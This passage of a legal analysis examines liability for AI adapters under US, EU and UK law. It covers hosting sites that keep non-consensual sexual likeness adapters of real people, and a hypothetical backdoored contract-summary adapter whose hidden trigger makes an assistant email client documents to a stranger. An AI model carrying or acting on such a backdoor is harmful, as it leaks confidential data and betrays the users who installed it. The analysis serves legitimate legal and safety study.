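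Britain's law on hacking tools takes a different approach to a similar problem. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to make a hacking program intending someone to use it for a crime, or to supply one believing that someone is likely to. Security researchers can therefore keep such programs for legitimate work. That approach would be too lenient here if it let people collect adapters of real victims and claim that they never meant to run them. Unlike hacking programs, which have many honest uses, these adapters have almost none outside investigation and research.

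A better compromise would be to keep possession as an offence but make the prosecution prove that the defendant knew or suspected what the file was. Tennessee already requires proof of knowledge. This change would rarely help someone who bought an adapter advertised for abuse, but it would protect someone who downloaded a mislabelled file, and they wouldn't have to prove their ignorance. Researchers would still need a separate exemption because they know what they are looking for.

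## When sharing sites are liable for the adapters they host

A victim often can't find out who uploaded an adapter, so she complains to the site. Suppose a site hosts an image adapter named after a real woman, Anna, and tagged as pornographic. The page shows three realistic, explicit AI-generated pictures of her as samples. Anna is an adult and never agreed to this. She sends the site a link and asks it to remove everything, but the site leaves it all up.

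The first case is a site that only stores the adapter and lists it in search results. As of early December 2026, US law would probably require the site to remove the pictures but not the adapter. In the EU the site would risk damages and fines for keeping either, and in the UK it might be committing a crime. No court in any of the three appears to have ruled on a site's liability for such an adapter, so these answers are based on the statutes' wording and on cases about other kinds of content.

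### United States

Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1996, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The word "information" is broad enough to include an adapter, which is a file of numbers. If Anna sues the site for invading her privacy, Section 230 blocks her claim because she is in effect arguing that the site should have stopped publishing the uploader's file. Her complaint to the site doesn't change this, because a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that a company keeps its protection even after someone tells it about harmful content, and most other courts have agreed.

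One of Anna's two possible ways around Section 230 is its exception for intellectual property law. Many states give people a right to control the commercial use of their name and face, but appeals courts disagree about whether the exception covers that right. The court covering Pennsylvania held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that it does, while the court covering California had limited the exception to federal intellectual property in 2007. Hepp was a television presenter, and someone whose face has no commercial value might struggle even in Pennsylvania.

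Anna could also sue if the site promised to remove the page and then didn't, a risk the site avoids if it never replies. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), an appeals court let a woman sue Yahoo over an employee's promise to take down fake profiles that her former boyfriend had posted with nude pictures of her.

Section 230 also has an exception for federal crimes, but the exception doesn't cover state crimes, and courts have mostly refused to apply it to civil suits. The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) created a federal crime that fits the sample pictures. It covers knowingly publishing a fake intimate image that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from a real one, if the person shown didn't consent and the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years when the victim is an adult. The uploader could be guilty, but the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *President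 Trump Signs “Take It Down Act” Into Law* (2025), concluded that the offence appears to target people who post images, not platforms.

Platforms have a separate duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. According to the National Law Review, this duty took effect on 19 May 2026. It applies to sites that mainly provide a forum for user content, which should include a site for sharing models and pictures. Anna's request must include her handwritten or electronic signature and a statement that she believes in good faith that the pictures are non-consensual. If her first message contained only a link and a demand, the 48 hours may not have started.

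The duty under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* covers an "intimate visual depiction", and the adapter probably isn't one. The term relies on the same federal definition of stored image data as the child abuse laws, so a court would have to stretch it just as far to include an adapter. The site could therefore comply by deleting the three pictures and keeping a file that lets anyone make more. If it ignored Anna completely, the Federal Trade Commission could take action, but the Act doesn't give her a right to sue the site.

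Some state laws go further. A 2025 California law lets victims sue people who knowingly help others create or publish sexual deepfakes. It also covers companies that keep supplying services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence of what the site does. But Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law, so Anna would probably have to show that the sharing site did more than host the adapter.

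Lawsuits against nudification tools, which make fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs, avoid much of this problem because the operators make the pictures themselves. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites in 2024. One company settled for $100,000 and agreed to stop.

### European Union

The Digital Services Act covers any hosting service offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. A host isn't liable for a user's illegal content if it doesn't know about the content and removes it promptly after finding out. A report counts as knowledge if a careful host could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content was illegal. Anna's complaint probably qualifies, since the page shows a real name and a pornographic tag and she has explained that she didn't consent.

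The site loses its protection by leaving the page up. It can also be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if it breaches its own duties, such as the duty to make a timely decision on Anna's report. The Digital Services Act's definition of illegal content covers more than pictures, because it includes information that is illegal "in relation to an activity". However, the Act doesn't determine whether the adapter is illegal, so Anna needs another law to establish that.

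Data protection law is probably Anna's best option. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model contains personal data if it is designed to produce personal data about the people it was trained on, such as a model that imitates a person's voice. A likeness adapter imitates a person's face in the same way, so Anna could demand its erasure and claim compensation.

A site may be liable for hosting a likeness adapter even before the person depicted complains. *Russmedia*, decided by the EU's highest court in December 2025, concerned a false advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services. The court held that the site's operator should have checked, before publication, whether the advertiser was the woman or had her consent, and that the legal protection for hosts didn't excuse it from this duty. The case involved an advertising marketplace and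 older hosting rules, so courts may not treat a model-sharing site in the same way. If they do, sites that accept likeness adapters from anonymous uploaders would face serious legal risk.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also amends the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). An independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover.

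Supplying a system breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such images. Supplying a general image generator can also break the ban if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make the images with it without significant technical changes, and the supplier hasn't added reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by trying to make prohibited material.

Anna's difficulty is that the ban applies to AI "systems". According to the AI Act's introductory notes, a model needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. An adapter is less complete than a model, so a site that only stores one probably isn't supplying a system. A regulator might reply that the user needs only a few clicks to add the adapter to free software. The notes to the 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, mention open-source releases when discussing how suppliers should respond to misuse, so lawmakers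 at least considered downloadable systems. The Commission may clarify the point soon. It is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report.

### United Kingdom

The site's clearest legal threat is in England and Wales, where the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence since 29 June to make or supply a generator of fake intimate images. The definition includes anything for "facilitating the creation of" such images, so it is a weak defence to say that the adapter needs a base model to work. A court would consider whether a reasonable person would think the adapter was supplied for that use, which is hard to deny when Anna's name appears beside a pornographic tag. The maximum sentence is three years, and a director who agreed to keep the file could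 be guilty along with the company.

A host is exempt if it didn't know that a user's file was a generator when it received the file, and removed it promptly after finding out. The site lost that exemption when it understood Anna's complaint and did nothing. Prosecutors would still have to show that leaving a file available for download amounts to supplying it. The site would have a defence if it could prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use, but that would be very hard to prove after it ignored a complaint from the woman in the pictures.

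The site's location could matter more. The offence covers acts abroad by British nationals and UK companies, so an American company might argue that the offence does not apply because it supplied the file from the United States. Prosecutors could answer that it supplied the file to people in England. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the offence, but there appears to be no decided case.

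Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, can act against foreign companies under the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom's *Protecting people in the UK from illegal online content* (2025) explains that the Act's duties apply to any service with links to the UK, such as a significant number of British users. These services must remove illegal content quickly once they know about it, and Ofcom can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

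This duty clearly covers the sample pictures, because sharing realistic fake intimate images without consent is already a crime. Whether it covers the adapter is less certain. The Online Safety Act defines content to include "data of any description", but its test for illegal content refers to words, images, speech or sounds, and an adapter is none of these. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* describes a new duty to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours. That duty covers illegally shared images, so it would help Anna with the pictures but not the adapter.

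Civitai responded to the Online Safety Act by blocking UK visitors. A forum post, *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, reproduces its notice that the block would begin at the end of 24 July 2025. The company said it couldn't feasibly comply, citing biometric age checks, complex risk assessments and personal liability for staff. It doesn't appear to have announced an end to the block since. In September 2026 Ofcom opened an enforcement programme, and Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that several of the 25 services Ofcom contacted had also blocked British users.

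Blocking British visitors reduces a site's legal risk, but Ofcom keeps sites that do this on a watchlist (Ofcom, 2025). Blocking also does little for a British victim. People elsewhere can still download an adapter that generates images of her, and she may need a friend abroad to find the page she wants to report.

### When the site does more than host

A host's knowledge matters most in Europe, where the host usually isn't liable for content until somebody reports it. A site that receives a complaint about one page doesn't automatically know about copies with names like "Test model". But in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the EU's highest court held that national courts may order a host to remove identical copies of illegal content. A site can easily find copies of an adapter by comparing file hashes, as long as nobody has altered the file.

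A site that runs bounties for adapters is in a weaker legal position than one that only stores them, especially if it takes a fee. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a US company took customers' requests for confidential telephone records and paid researchers to obtain them. An appeals court held that Section 230 didn't protect the company, because it had helped develop the illegal content. A bounty site could still argue that its users choose what to request and provide the money.

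In the UK, the requester may be guilty too. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* created offences of making a fake intimate image of an adult and of requesting one. Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill* gives 6 February 2026 as their start date. A person who asks only for an adapter hasn't literally requested an image, although whoever makes the adapter may commit the generator offence. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) describes a government plan to make both image offences "priority offences". Sites would then have to try to prevent users from encountering this content, without waiting for a complaint.

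The law on recommendations is less settled. In 2024 the appeals court covering Pennsylvania held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 didn't protect them. The appeals court covering New York had reached the opposite result in a 2019 case about Facebook. In the EU, a host doesn't normally lose its protection by automatically listing similar models, but it can by actively promoting them. A site where staff picked Anna's adapter for the front page would therefore take a bigger risk than one whose software listed it under "related".

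A site's legal position changes most when it runs the adapter itself. If visitors can type a prompt and get a picture of Anna from the site's own computers, the site is operating a complete AI system and the new EU ban applies directly. The British offence also covers a "service". In the United States, helping to make the picture weakens the site's claim under Section 230 that somebody else provided the information. No American appeals court appears to have decided how Section 230 applies to AI-generated pictures.

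This problem also arises with the image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face that undressed people on request. Their creators may be the suppliers under EU law, but Hugging Face provides the pages and often the computing power, so it may also be responsible.

### When a backdoored adapter harms the installer

Suppose the law firm installs its adapter for contract summaries, and a hidden trigger makes the assistant email a client's documents to a stranger. No reported court decision in any country appears to deal with a backdoored adapter, so lawyers would have to adapt older rules.

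If the uploader planted the backdoor, fraud is the simplest civil claim against them. The uploader described the adapter as a tool for summarising contracts while knowing that it also stole documents, and the firm relied on that description. Open-source licences usually disclaim all warranties, but courts generally don't let people use such terms to escape liability for their own fraud. The firm would first have to find the uploader, who may have used a false name and may have no money.

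Computer-misuse law also seems to apply. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation. The uploader would argue that they never entered the firm's system and that the firm chose to run the adapter. The firm could answer that it had authorised summaries, not emails to strangers, and that the same excuse would protect anyone who disguised malware as a useful program. Victims can sue under the statute if their losses, which can include the cost of investigating the leak, reach $5,000 in a year.

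The UK's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain unauthorised access to data. An uploader who trained an adapter to send out a firm's documents seems to have done this, even without logging in to the firm's computers. The Act doesn't create civil claims, so the firm would have to sue for something else, such as breach of confidence.

An honest uploader may have published the backdoor after merging in someone else's adapter. Without intent to steal, fraud and computer-misuse claims would fail, and the US computer-misuse statute expressly rules out civil suits for negligently designed software. An ordinary negligence claim would also be difficult, because American and English courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers. The firm would also have to show that reasonable checks would probably have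 prevented the harm, which it couldn't do if the best available test had only an even chance of finding the backdoor. The uploader could also blame the firm for letting a stranger's adapter send email without approval.

The host is usually harder to sue than the uploader. In the United States, Section 230 would probably bar a claim that the site should have screened or removed the file. Section 230 wouldn't cover the site's own statements, so a firm that relied on a "safe" badge might argue that the badge was misleading. But if the site explains that its scan looks only for malware, the badge is accurate even on a backdoored adapter. In the EU, the host would normally be protected from liability until it learned of the backdoor. A researcher's report that included the trigger and a demonstration would count as notice, but an unexplained score from a tool that scans adapter weights might not.

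Product-liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The EU's new directive includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The law firm couldn't use it, because only individuals can claim and it doesn't cover leaks of business documents. A patient injured by medical advice from a backdoored adapter would have a better claim, as would a hobbyist whose personal files the model deleted. But the directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which describes most adapters that hobbyists share. The patient would have a stronger case against a company that built the adapter into a paid product.

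The equivalent UK law covers "goods", and it is doubtful whether a downloaded file qualifies. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after a teenager's death, but the parties later settled. Even if an adapter counted as a product, most states wouldn't allow a product-liability claim for purely financial loss.

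The law firm is therefore more likely to be sued successfully than to recover its own losses. Its clients know who it is, and the firm owed them confidentiality, chose the adapter and gave it access to their files.
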